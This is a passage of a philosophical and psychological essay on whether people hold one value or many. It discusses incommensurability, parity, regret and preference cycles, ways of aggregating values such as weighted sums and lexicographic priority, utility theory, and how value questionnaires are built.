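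Monists can accept that many different things are good. *Value Pluralism* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of painting a picture, which produces beauty, and reading a book, which produces knowledge. A monist can treat beauty and knowledge as two sources of the same basic good. But this basic good must really be one thing, and such a good is hard to find. "Well-being", for instance, may be only a collective name for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and so on. If so, someone who calls well-being the only good is actually a pluralist.

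### Many goods and many values

Writers on both sides call the basic goods "values", the same word that psychologists use for the standards people hold. But we can infer little about the number of standards from the number of basic goods. Even if pleasure is the only basic good, a nurse can judge her conduct by honesty, loyalty and fairness without ever thinking about the total amount of pleasure in the world. A hedonist might even prefer her to do so, because people who constantly try to produce the best consequences often fail. For this reason, many moral philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. A monist about what makes acts right can still recommend that people decide by several standards.

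Suppose instead that there are many basic goods. A miser who judges everything by its effect on his savings still has only one value. He misses most of what is good, but pluralism allows for people like him. Montes and Sierra could therefore be right that agents rarely have only one value even if monists are right about goods. An argument for pluralism supports their claim only if one of its steps concerns what people actually care about.

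### Ideals that exclude one another

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin attacked the belief that all genuine ideals must in the end be compatible. He attributed this belief to philosophers from Plato to the last followers of Marx. Berlin argues that some of the ends people pursue for their own sake, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy, conflict by nature, not only because time and money are short. As he put it in a 1988 address printed in The New York Review of Books, "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". Rigorous justice likewise leaves no room for mercy. Berlin answers that anyone who describes a perfect world with both in full no longer means by "justice" and "mercy" what the rest of us mean. He concludes that nobody can have every good thing, even in principle, and that any choice between such ends may cause an irreparable loss.

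Bernard Williams (1981), in *Conflicts of values*, credits Berlin with seeing that nobody could eliminate all conflicts between values without losing something of value. A judge who stopped caring about mercy, for example, would find sentencing easier but would lose a value worth keeping.

A monist can accept nearly all of this. A hedonist with one free evening can't go to both a concert and a party, even if he thinks both are good only for the pleasure they give. Goods can therefore exclude one another without being good for different reasons. Berlin also says that human goals are not all commensurable, meaning that no single scale can measure them all. This doesn't follow from their incompatibility either. He argues that grading everything on one scale would reduce moral decisions to slide-rule calculations and deny that people are free. This argument seems weak, because someone who has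 done the calculation is still free to ignore it.

Thomas Nagel stresses in *Pluralism and Coherence* that Berlin meant real values that give people reasons for action, not just the attitudes of particular groups or individuals. Yet Berlin's evidence comes from history, literature and everyday experience, and most of it is about attitudes. He observes that values easily clash within one person. If so, many people hold more than one value, whether or not everything they care about is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2008 paper by Gill and Nichols as confirming that people experience values as plural. Berlin doesn't think everyone feels the conflict. He says some people obey a leader without question or have reached convictions that leave no room for doubt. He calls them happy but short-sighted.

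### What the better choice leaves out

In *Ethical consistency*, Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Someone who realizes they believe both that a shop is open on Mondays and that it is closed gives up one of the beliefs and has no reason to regret losing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams held that rational people must regard conflicts of belief as ones they could ultimately eliminate, but need not regard ethical conflicts this way. A woman who breaks a promise to a friend in order to take a stranger to hospital may be sure that she did right and still regret breaking the promise. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

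Michael Stocker used regret of this kind to argue for pluralism. Suppose someone rightly spends an afternoon discussing philosophy instead of lying on the beach. He can rationally regret missing the beach only if it would have given him something the discussion did not. If pleasure were the only good, the better afternoon would offer more of it, and he would have no more to regret than someone who takes a twenty-pound note over a ten. Since such regret can be rational, the two afternoons must offer different goods, in this case understanding and pleasure.

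Stocker (1996) limits this argument to rational regret about something the person could have done but still believes he was right not to do. Wishing one had more to give doesn't require plural goods, and Stocker thinks weakness of will doesn't either. Martha Nussbaum and David Wiggins had argued that someone who knowingly takes the worse option must be choosing a different good, since nobody would knowingly choose less of the same thing. Stocker replied that a hedonist can know which of two options is more pleasant and still find the other more attractive because it is unusual, since finding something attractive isn't the same as valuing it.

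Hurka (1996) argues that rational regret requires only a different instance of a good, not a different kind of good. A person who gives ten units of pleasure to Ben when she could have given five to Ann can regret that Ann got nothing. She can also regret missing a pleasure she would have had at another time, or one that would have felt different, as eating bagels feels different from discussing philosophy. In each case the smaller pleasure is not part of the larger one, so choosing the larger one means missing the smaller one.

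Hurka derives this from a general view about how people should divide their affection between goods. On this view, it is appropriate before the choice to want both goods in proportion to how good they are, and wanting the lesser one doesn't require thinking it is of a different kind. After the choice, it is still appropriate to want the lesser good, and that desire is now regret. Hooker (1996) considers this a conclusive refutation of the argument from regret. Hurka is a moderate pluralist, as another commentary in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service points out, so he was attacking an argument for a view he shares.

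Stocker has a good counterexample to Hurka's view. He can't see how he could rationally regret enjoying the film *Fargo* at a theatre on 68th Street rather than having exactly the same pleasure at one on 83rd Street. Hurka's view seems to imply that he should regret it, because the pleasure he missed is a separate instance and just as good. Apparently, missing a pleasure is a loss only if something else about it matters, such as who would have had it. Stocker infers that each person is a separate "locus of value", and gives the example of a parent who regrets having to spend most of his free time with a sick child instead of dividing it more equally between the child and his brother. A theory on which it matters who gets the pleasure, and not only how much there is, would then already be pluralist.

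Hurka thinks the number of basic goods depends only on how a theory explains why good things are good. If Ann's pleasure and Ben's are both good simply because they are pleasures, there is one explanation and therefore one good, whatever the theory's rule for distributing it. This seems better than Stocker's way of counting, under which a theory concerned only with pleasure could contain as many goods as there are people. But Hurka still needs to explain why nobody minds about the other theatre.

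The dispute is about goods rather than minds, because it concerns which regrets are rational, and Hurka uses "rational" to mean fitting. People feel regret, which is a fact about minds, but this doesn't show that they hold several values. Someone who cared only about pleasure could regret that Ann got none. A person's explanation of her regret would be more informative. If she says "Ann would have enjoyed it", a single value can account for both her choice and her regret. If she says "it was Ann's turn", she is also judging by fairness.

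### Two careers and a small pay rise

Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares careers in law and philosophy. If neither career is better than the other, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay makes the legal career better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the career in philosophy. If so, the original careers were not equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. The original legal career is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the philosophical one.

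This is a problem for any monist who thinks good things differ only in how much of the basic good they contain, since one amount is always more than, less than or equal to another. Not every monist has this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports Chang's point that Mill thought pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, which might make some of them impossible to compare.

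One objection is that one career may be better although we can't tell which. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance is unlikely. A woman tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first, but not better than the coffee. She is probably not missing any fact, since she is the authority on what tastes better to her. Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade before she savours the tea, so Chang also offers a choice between two dresses seen at the same time.

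Chang concedes that nobody has this kind of authority over which career is better. But she imagines a hiring committee that thoroughly studies the work of two philosophers and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Anyone who says the committee is wrong has to explain why careful people make this mistake so often.

The tea case is more informative about minds than the career case, because it concerns what one person prefers. Ronald de Sousa had already stated the argument in terms of preference and indifference in 1974. But the woman judges both drinks by one standard, how good they taste to her, and still can't rank them, so the case doesn't show that she has several values. Conversely, someone who judged jobs by both security and independence could rank every job if they always treated a certain amount of one as worth a certain amount of the other. Whether people can rank all their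 options is therefore a poor guide to how many values they have.

John Broome and others explain the careers case by the vagueness of "better than". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career. One of the three ordinary relations would then hold, but it would be indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the pay-rise reasoning can't show whether the comparison is vague in this way or really fails.

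Another version of Chang's argument shows why vagueness is a threat. The legal career starts with a salary so low that it is clearly worse than the philosophical one, and the salary rises a dollar at a time until the legal career is clearly better. If a single dollar can't turn the worse career into the better one, there must be a salary in between at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a difference of one dollar would be enough after all.

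But assuming that one dollar never makes the difference is like assuming that one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not, which leads to the conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but denies that her argument has the same flaw. Broome argued that vagueness rules out cases in which all three relations fail. His argument depends on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples, and Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* describes a formal model that allows both vagueness and such cases. Vagueness is still a plausible explanation of the careers case, though, and it has the advantage that everyone already accepts that some words are vague.

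### A fourth way to compare

Raz concludes that if neither career is better than the other and they are not equally good, they are incomparable, so there is no truth about how they compare. Chang thinks they may instead be "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If such a small difference can't make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo.

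Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", and the series of sculptors does look a lot like the series of hairs. Derek Parfit preferred to call such pairs roughly equal, and thought that someone who knew all the facts would still find the comparison imprecise. Even if Chang's chain of sculptors fails, anyone can compare the pair in its last link, Mozart and Talentlessi, although they work in entirely different arts.

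### Comparing without a common scale

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). If it means lacking a common scale, goods can be plural without being incommensurable. A pluralist could hold that knowledge and pleasure are good for separate reasons, and that a certain amount of one is always as good as a certain amount of the other. The scale would measure how much each good counts without explaining why it counts. James Griffin, for example, thought that people can rank different goods by their worth to a life without treating that worth as a further good, although it is hard to say how this differs from monism.

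People can also compare things without a common scale. Williams pointed out that they weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without treating either as a form of the other. Stocker suggests that someone deciding between the beach and philosophy can ask which would make for a better day. This does not explain how much the pleasure of the beach should count against the understanding gained from philosophy. If a better day is defined as one with certain proportions of each, as a martini is defined by its proportions of gin and vermouth, the phrase explains nothing. If a better day is a good in its own right, Stocker's view is close to monism. But people do make such comparisons, and philosophers' difficulty in explaining how is little reason to think they can't. Berlin denied that all goals are commensurable, yet he recommended compromises between liberty and equality and thought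 that the first public duty was to avoid extreme suffering.

### What a chooser may do

The person choosing between two careers has a stake in which explanation is right. If she is ignorant, one choice may be a mistake, and she has a reason to find out more. If "better" is vague, it may be indeterminate which choice she can justify. If the careers are incomparable, whether she can justify choosing either depends on what justification requires. One rule requires her choice to be at least as good as every alternative, so she can't justify either career. Amartya Sen's weaker rule requires only that her choice not be worse than any alternative, so she can justify either.

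Raz also permits both. He holds that reasons often only make options eligible, and that people then simply choose among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pluralism objects that this suits a choice between a banana and a pear better than a moral choice, because a moral choice should rest on reasons. Chang holds that a justified choice requires some positive comparison, but she counts being on a par as such a comparison. She would therefore permit either career if the two are on a par, and neither if they are truly incomparable.

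Allowing someone to choose either option when neither is better seems to permit a series of choices that leaves her worse off. A clarinettist might switch to a slightly worse legal career than the one she turned down, and then to a slightly worse musical career than her first, since at each step neither option is better. If she then pays to get her first career back, she has the same career and less money. Broome thinks that she may change her mind as long as she disowns her earlier choice. Chang thinks that someone whose options are on a par can create a reason to stay with one by committing herself to it. This is close to Bratman's idea that a policy can settle a choice that judgements of worth leave open.

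According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurability, Rabinowicz holds that one option is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and that two are on a par if reason permits people to prefer either. Two graduates could then reasonably choose differently between law and music because one gives priority to security and the other to self-expression. If each had a definite preference, a psychologist who studied them would find no sign that the careers are on a par.

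Raz also argues that some people value a thing partly by refusing to compare it. People offered money to leave a spouse for a month are typically indignant. Raz's explanation is that only people who believe companionship and money are incomparable are capable of this kind of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because people who took the money would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that incomparability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. This objection is reasonable against a theory of what companionship is worth, but much weaker against a description of what a spouse believes. Psychologists can test such a description by offering people similar trades.

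## How several values combine into one preference

A person could in principle have preferences without any values, by remembering which state she prefers in every possible pair. But even if states differ in only twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether she has a garden or lives near her sister, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, and she would have to remember about 550 billion preferences. If she instead gives each feature a score and adds up the scores of the features that a state has, she can work out the entire ranking from twenty numbers.

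### Why nobody could store a full ranking

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock uses numbers like these to argue that neither a person nor a robot could store its preferences as a ranking. He first shortens the ranking by leaving out conditions that make no difference. If someone doesn't care what colour shoes a dinner guest wears, dinner with a guest in brown shoes doesn't need a separate entry. But every combination of the conditions that do matter still needs its own entry. Pollock thinks that at least 150 simple conditions matter to a human being, and calculates that the ranking would have at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. This seems to be a miscount, since 150 conditions have only 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. But he also cites an estimate that the brain holds around 10⁹ bits, which is too few for a ranking of either size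 but enough for a few hundred scores.

The scores must be more than positions in a ranking, because positions cannot be added together. If a woman ranks a pay rise above a shorter commute, and a shorter commute above a bigger office, we still cannot tell whether she would give up the pay rise to get the other two together. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 fit her ranking, and so do scores of 5, 3 and 1, but she would make the trade only with the first set. Pollock adds that agents need such quantities to judge risky plans, since they have to multiply the worth of each outcome by its probability.

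Adding works only for conditions that are independent in Pollock's sense, meaning that the score of two together equals the sum of their separate scores: V(P & Q) = V(P) + V(Q). His counterexample is a dish of vanilla ice cream that a friend offers on condition that the agent eats a dill pickle first. Pollock proposes that the agent assume independence by default and store a separate score for each exception, such as ice cream after a pickle. When two stored combinations overlap, he subtracts the score of the overlap. If ice cream scores 5, ice cream with hot fudge 8 and ice cream with a friend 11, then ice cream with both scores 8 + 11 − 5 = 14, which counts the ice cream only once. This method saves storage space only if exceptions are fairly rare.

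The argument against stored rankings is convincing, but the scores that replace them need not come from values. Someone could have separate scores for ice cream, gardens and short commutes without having any general standard. A value adds the generative power that Miceli and Castelfranchi described, so a person who values security does not need a stored score for every lock, contract and insurance policy.

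Pollock considers how to make an artificial agent value democracy. Its designer can't simply enter a score, because the agent would first need the concept of democracy, which requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. He concludes that a sophisticated agent has to build up its scores as it learns. It also has to correct them. In one of his examples, a woman longs to travel abroad until she finds that she hates the flights and the food. Pollock thinks she would be irrational to keep wanting to travel.

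### Preferences from motivating properties

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) propose that an agent's preferences depend on which considerations currently motivate the agent and on a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of considerations. The agent prefers one option to another when the combination of motivating considerations true of the first ranks higher than the combination true of the second.

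Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, illustrate this with four cakes, each of them sweet or not and healthy or not. The agent's weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When both properties motivate him, he prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When only sweetness motivates him, he prefers the sweet one and doesn't mind whether it is healthy. When neither does, he is indifferent among all four. His preferences change with the properties that motivate him, but the weighing relation stays the same. Someone who has had gallstones may likewise stop considering whether food tastes rich and consider only whether it is healthy. Schwartz similarly said that values have to come to mind, as well as be important, to have an effect.

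Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation underlies all of an agent's preferences if and only if two conditions hold. First, the agent is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a further property begins to motivate him, his preference between two options that both lack it does not change. The proof also assumes that if two sets of properties can each motivate the agent, the properties they have in common can do so on their own. They leave open whether the weighing relation consists of judgements about what is better or only of dispositions to prefer, so philosophers who disagree about what valuing is can all use the theory.

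A weighing relation need not be shorter than the ranking that Pollock rejected. Twenty properties have 1,048,576 combinations, and the relation could rank these in any order. To fit in a mind, it needs more structure, such as scores that add up, or a limit on how many properties can motivate someone at once. A limit would also make the theory easier to test. Dietrich and List point out that if no more than three properties can motivate an agent at a time, the agent can distinguish at most eight levels of preference. Someone who ranked nine cakes without a tie would refute that hypothesis.

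### Three jobs and four rules

The weighing relation doesn't tell us how an agent arrives at it. Suppose that a graduate judges three jobs by income, free time and usefulness to others, and gives each job a score from 0 to 9 by each value:

| Job | Income | Free time | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Each column contains her value-based preferences. Judging by free time alone, for example, she prefers B to C and C to A. She still needs a rule for combining the columns.

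A weighted sum multiplies each score by the weight of its value and adds the results. If her weights are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for free time and 0.2 for usefulness, job A gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.4, B gets 6.2 and C gets 5.3, so she prefers A. If they are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, A gets 5.9, B gets 6.2 and C gets 5.6, so she prefers B. Income has the highest weight and usefulness the lowest in both cases, so someone who knows only the order of her values can't tell whether she will choose A or B. They can rule out C, because B's lead over C is twice the amount by which income outweighs usefulness plus three times the amount by which free time outweighs it, which is positive whenever usefulness has the lowest weight.

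Weights also depend on the scale of the scores. If the graduate spread the same three salaries over a scale from 0 to 18, every income score would double, and weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 would put A first instead of B. To keep her original preferences, she would have to halve the weight of income. A weight is a rate of exchange, so we learn little from "Income matters more to me than free time" unless the speaker adds how much of each.

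Lexicographic priority ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The graduate compares the jobs by her most important value and considers the next one only if there is a tie. If income comes first she takes A, if free time comes first she takes B, and if usefulness comes first she takes C. She makes no trade-offs, so with income first she would prefer a job that scored 5, 0 and 0 to one that scored 4, 9 and 9. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes such an ordering as one in which some kinds of value matter infinitely more than others. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 have the same effect if all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and give the three jobs totals of 935, 684 and 459. If scores can include fractions, these weights can produce a different ranking, but exact ties are then rare, so the lower-ranked values hardly ever matter under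 lexicographic priority.

Satisfaction thresholds set a minimum for each value. If the graduate requires a score of at least 4 on every value, she rejects A because it leaves too little free time, and accepts both B and C. She then needs a way to choose between them. Herbert Simon's "satisficing" agent takes the first acceptable option it finds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a rule that keeps some values within limits and maximises others. Under that rule, she would take B if income is the value to maximise. If she raises every minimum to 5, no job is acceptable, and she has to lower her standards or keep looking.

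The most cautious rule is to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This rule needs no weights or thresholds, but it gives only a partial ranking. The graduate would prefer A to a job that scored 8, 3 and 5, but she would have no preference between A, B and C. The rule also becomes less useful the more values she has. If the scores are unrelated and never tie, the chance that one of two options beats the other on every value is one in four with three values, and one in 512 with ten. Where the rule gives no preference, the jobs may be incomparable or on a par, or she may only not have decided on her weights yet.

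### When scores add up

A weighted sum works only if the importance of each value does not depend on how well the options satisfy the others. More precisely, if two options score the same on one value, changing that shared score must not change which option the agent prefers.

Suppose the graduate compares a job that scores 8 for income and 2 for free time with one that scores 5 and 6, and both jobs are equally useful. In a weighted sum, usefulness cancels out, so the difference between the totals is always three times the weight of income minus four times the weight of free time. But she might prefer the better-paid job if both are very useful, because she wouldn't mind the long hours, and prefer the one with more free time if both are pointless. These preferences are sensible, but no set of weights can reproduce them.

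Dietrich and List call a weighing relation "separable" if it meets a condition of this kind. When a new property begins to motivate the agent, a preference between two options must stay the same if both have the property, as well as if both lack it. They prefer not to require separability, because how much one property matters may depend on which others motivate the agent. Pollock assumes independence and then lists exceptions, which is probably closer to what a mind with limited storage would do.

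Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that an agent's preferences can be represented by adding up scores for each value if there are at least three values, every group of values is independent of the rest, and preferences vary smoothly. The agent may have to rescale the scores before adding them, for example because the step from 8 to 9 in income matters less to her than the step from 2 to 3.

### Cycles within one person

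A graduate who cannot settle on weights might count values instead, and prefer whichever job is better by at least two of the three. She would then prefer A to B, because of income and usefulness, and B to C, because of income and free time. But she would also prefer C to A, because of free time and usefulness. Her preferences form a cycle, so whichever job she takes, she prefers another. The same thing can happen when a group votes by majority. Theorists have known about this problem, called the Condorcet paradox, since the eighteenth century.

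The cycle arises because each difference counts once, whatever its size. A is one point better than B for usefulness, and B is five points better than A for free time, but the two differences count equally. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, because it gives every job a fixed total, and totals always form a ranking.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by many criteria can be expected to have cyclic preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, 17 students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as they would if they chose the partner who was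 better on more attributes. Nobody had the opposite cycle. The other 45 ranked the partners without a cycle, 21 of them by intelligence.

If all the students had tossed coins, about a quarter of them, or 15 or 16, would have produced a cycle, so the number of cycles is not evidence of anything by itself. The direction is stronger evidence, since coin tosses would send 17 cycles the same way only once in 65,536 times. But slips, rather than counting, could also explain the direction. A student who goes by intelligence alone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z. If she slips and picks Z over X, she produces exactly the cycle that May found. A single slip by a student who goes only by looks, or only by wealth, can also produce this cycle and never the opposite one. Such slips probably don't explain all 17 cases, because each student would have had to confuse the two candidates who differed most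 in the attribute she cared about. To find out, a researcher would have to put the same choices to the same students several times. The choices were also hypothetical, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the experiment as rather informal.

Other sensible-looking rules can lead to cycles. The psychologist Amos Tversky imagined an employer who hires the more intelligent candidate, but ignores small differences in IQ because the tests are unreliable, and in those cases goes by experience. If he ignores differences of up to three points, he prefers a candidate with an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience to one with 117 and three years, and prefers that one to a candidate with 120 and no experience, but he prefers the candidate with 120 to the one with 115. (Bar-Hillel and Margalit have him ignore only differences of less than three points, but then he would prefer the candidate with 120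 to the one with 117, and there would be no cycle.) Cycles can arise even if the rule requires nearly all of an agent's values to agree. If an agent with twelve values prefers any option that is better by eleven of them, twelve options are enough for a cycle.

Researchers disagree about whether people have cyclic preferences or just choose inconsistently. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of cycles was lacking. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested lotteries designed to produce cycles. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. Each pays 5 dollars on average, but A pays more than B in five cases out of nine, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. Someone who always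 picks the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. With lotteries built on this principle, Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they allowed for inconsistent choices by people with an ordinary ranking. This is good evidence that cycles exist, but not that they are common in everyday choices.

A cycle can be expensive, like the clarinettist's changes of career. The graduate who counts values should be willing to pay a little to exchange job B for A, A for C, and C for B, which leaves her with the job she started with and less money. She could prevent this by permanently rejecting each job once she prefers another, but then her final choice depends on the order in which she compares them. Someone who wants her to choose B can offer her A and C first. Cycles can also affect other people. In *Stable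 marriage with general preferences*, Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann (2014) cite May's students as a reason to study matching problems in which the preferences on one side can take any form, including cycles. With ordinary rankings, there is always a way to pair everyone off so that no two people would rather have each other than their partners, but in their model there may be none.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that most people want to avoid cycles, and that people who find themselves in one are more inclined to make trade-offs between attributes. They think the case for avoiding cycles is strong but not always decisive, and *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) also argues that rationality forbids cycles only in some cases. The graduate can easily escape her cycle by using her scores, which already record how much better each job is, but this is not possible for someone who knows only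 which job is better on each value.

### What a utility function describes

If a person can rank a set of options without gaps or cycles, a utility function can usually summarise the ranking by assigning higher numbers to the options the person prefers. If the graduate prefers A to B and B to C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 7 and −4. Her preferences between gambles provide more information. If A gets 10 and C gets 0, and she is indifferent between B for certain and a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of C, then B gets 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey certain axioms has a utility function of this kind.

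Such a proof does not show how anyone makes decisions. Pollock points out that people rarely assign numbers to what they care about, even if a theorist could work out numbers from their preferences. The numbers also don't show which rule someone follows. A graduate with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 ranks the jobs A, B, C, and so does one who gives lexicographic priority to income. But if job B offered one more point of free time, its weighted total would rise to 6.5 and the first graduate would switch to it, while the second would still take A.

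Amartya Sen complained in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists expected one ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices, even though these can differ. A person who tries to stop torture because the thought of it makes her ill also benefits herself. If it doesn't upset her but she thinks it is wrong, she may try to stop it even if doing so makes her worse off. Sen called this second motive "commitment". An observer who assumed that people always choose what makes them better off would misunderstand her.

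In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman argues that one ranking of options is enough if it takes into account everything that matters to the person, including commitments. He calls such a ranking a total comparative evaluation. On this view, a preference is the result of judging options by all of one's values. But Hausman denies that choices alone reveal preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs. A diner who orders fish because he wrongly believes the beef has run out may still prefer beef.

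Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are a poor representation of values. They criticize attempts to align artificial agents with human values by inferring a utility function from people's choices. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option ranks above another, which may mean that someone tends to choose that option, likes it more or judges it better overall. Helpfulness and beauty are "thick" concepts, which describe an option as well as evaluating it. If we know that a viewer preferred one film to another, but not that she found it more beautiful, we will have trouble guessing what she would think of an unfamiliar kind of film.

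A designer could respond by including helpfulness as a feature in a weighted sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that helpfulness cannot simply be observed, because to judge whether an action was helpful, a person has to work out what someone else was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. They also object that a single total assumes people can always trade one value against another. In their example, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equal. They cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences. These gaps are evidence against representing preferences with a utility function but, as with Chang's tea drinker, they are poor evidence that someone has several values.

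Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps instead. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines the results as far as she can, and then acts on the resulting ranking, even if it is incomplete. The graduate's table would be the first step, and the rules for combining its columns are different ways of doing the second. They don't think that people go through all three steps every time, because habit can store the results of earlier decisions. The model fits the idea that people sometimes make up their preferences on the spot, but does not require it.

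Defenders of utility can reply that a utility function only summarises what people choose, a view that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. On this view, it can't misrepresent people's values because it isn't meant to describe anything in their minds. A railway company, for example, can estimate how many passengers it will lose by raising fares without knowing whether they care about comfort or thrift.

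This is a good defence of how economists use utility, but on this view utility isn't meant to explain choices. If someone's choices form a cycle, no utility function over those options can summarise them. May concluded that utility theory could not even approximate people's preferences in many economic situations, although most of his own students' choices did not form cycles.

A summary also depends on how the economist describes the options. Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. His choices are inconsistent if the options are described as "an apple" and "nothing". They become consistent if one option is described as "the last apple", but an economist would think of that description only because he knows about politeness. Dietrich and List extended their theory to such cases in *Reason-based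 choice and context-dependence* (2016) by allowing features of the context to motivate an agent as well as features of the option itself.

Prediction raises a similar difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her behaviour perfectly fits a utility function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and less to every other, but that function doesn't help a grocer predict what she will buy next week. He would do better to assume she prefers apples, and better still to find out whether she buys them for their taste or price.

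## What questionnaires show about how many values people hold

Psychologists have used questionnaires to ask people about their values since 1931, and hundreds of thousands of people have answered. Almost everyone appears to care about several things, but a questionnaire's format can partly determine this result, and some formats do so more than others.

### Sharing out points and ranking lists

Allport and Vernon's 1931 test covered six types of value: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) regard this list, like Rokeach's later one, as more or less arbitrary. In one part of the test, respondents divided three points between two answers that reflected different values, and in the other they ranked four answers. Everyone's scores added up to the same total, so a person could score higher on one value only by scoring lower on others.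 Someone who cared passionately about all six types could therefore get the same scores as someone who cared about none.

Rokeach gave people two lists of 18 values each to rank by their importance as guiding principles. One list contained end-states, such as equality and a comfortable life, and the other modes of conduct, such as honesty and obedience. Respondents couldn't rank two values equally or leave any out, so someone who cared only about a comfortable life would still have had to rank the other 17 end-states.

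Ranking also makes values look as if they conflict. The ranks from 1 to 18 always add up to 171, so nobody can move honesty up the list without moving something else down. This affects the correlations between values, which range from 1, when two scores rise together perfectly, to −1, when one always falls as the other rises. If ranks vary equally for every value, the average correlation between two values on a list of k is −1/(k − 1), whatever people actually value. That average is −0.06 for each of Rokeach's lists and −0.2 for Allport and Vernon's six types, whose points also have a fixed total.

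Schwartz also complains that Rokeach's survey leaves out tradition and power, and that Rokeach had no theory to guide his choice of items. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, looked for Schwartz's ten values in a Dutch panel whose members rate Rokeach's items instead of ranking them. They could build measures of all but tradition and power.

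### Ratings and portraits

In Schwartz's own survey, published in 1992, people rate 56 or 57 items as guiding principles in their lives. Each item has a short explanation, such as "correcting injustice, care for the weak" for social justice. Ratings run from 7 (supreme importance) to 0 (no importance), with −1 for items opposed to the person's principles. A respondent can give every item a 7, or one item a 7 and the rest 0, so the survey doesn't make people choose between values, and a person with only one value can report that.

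People with little schooling found these abstract items difficult, so Schwartz devised a questionnaire made of portraits. One describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents rate how much he is like them on a six-point scale. Schwartz and his colleagues simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Respondents start with the man and compare him with themselves, because if they started with themselves they might notice many differences unrelated to values. They never see the word "value", which fits Schwartz's view that people are seldom aware of their values unless those values conflict.

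Four of the six possible answers express some similarity, from "a little like me" to "very much like me". Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people tend to think it is good to find values important, so researchers need finer distinctions among the positive answers. The drawback is that respondents have twice as many ways to accept a value as to reject it.

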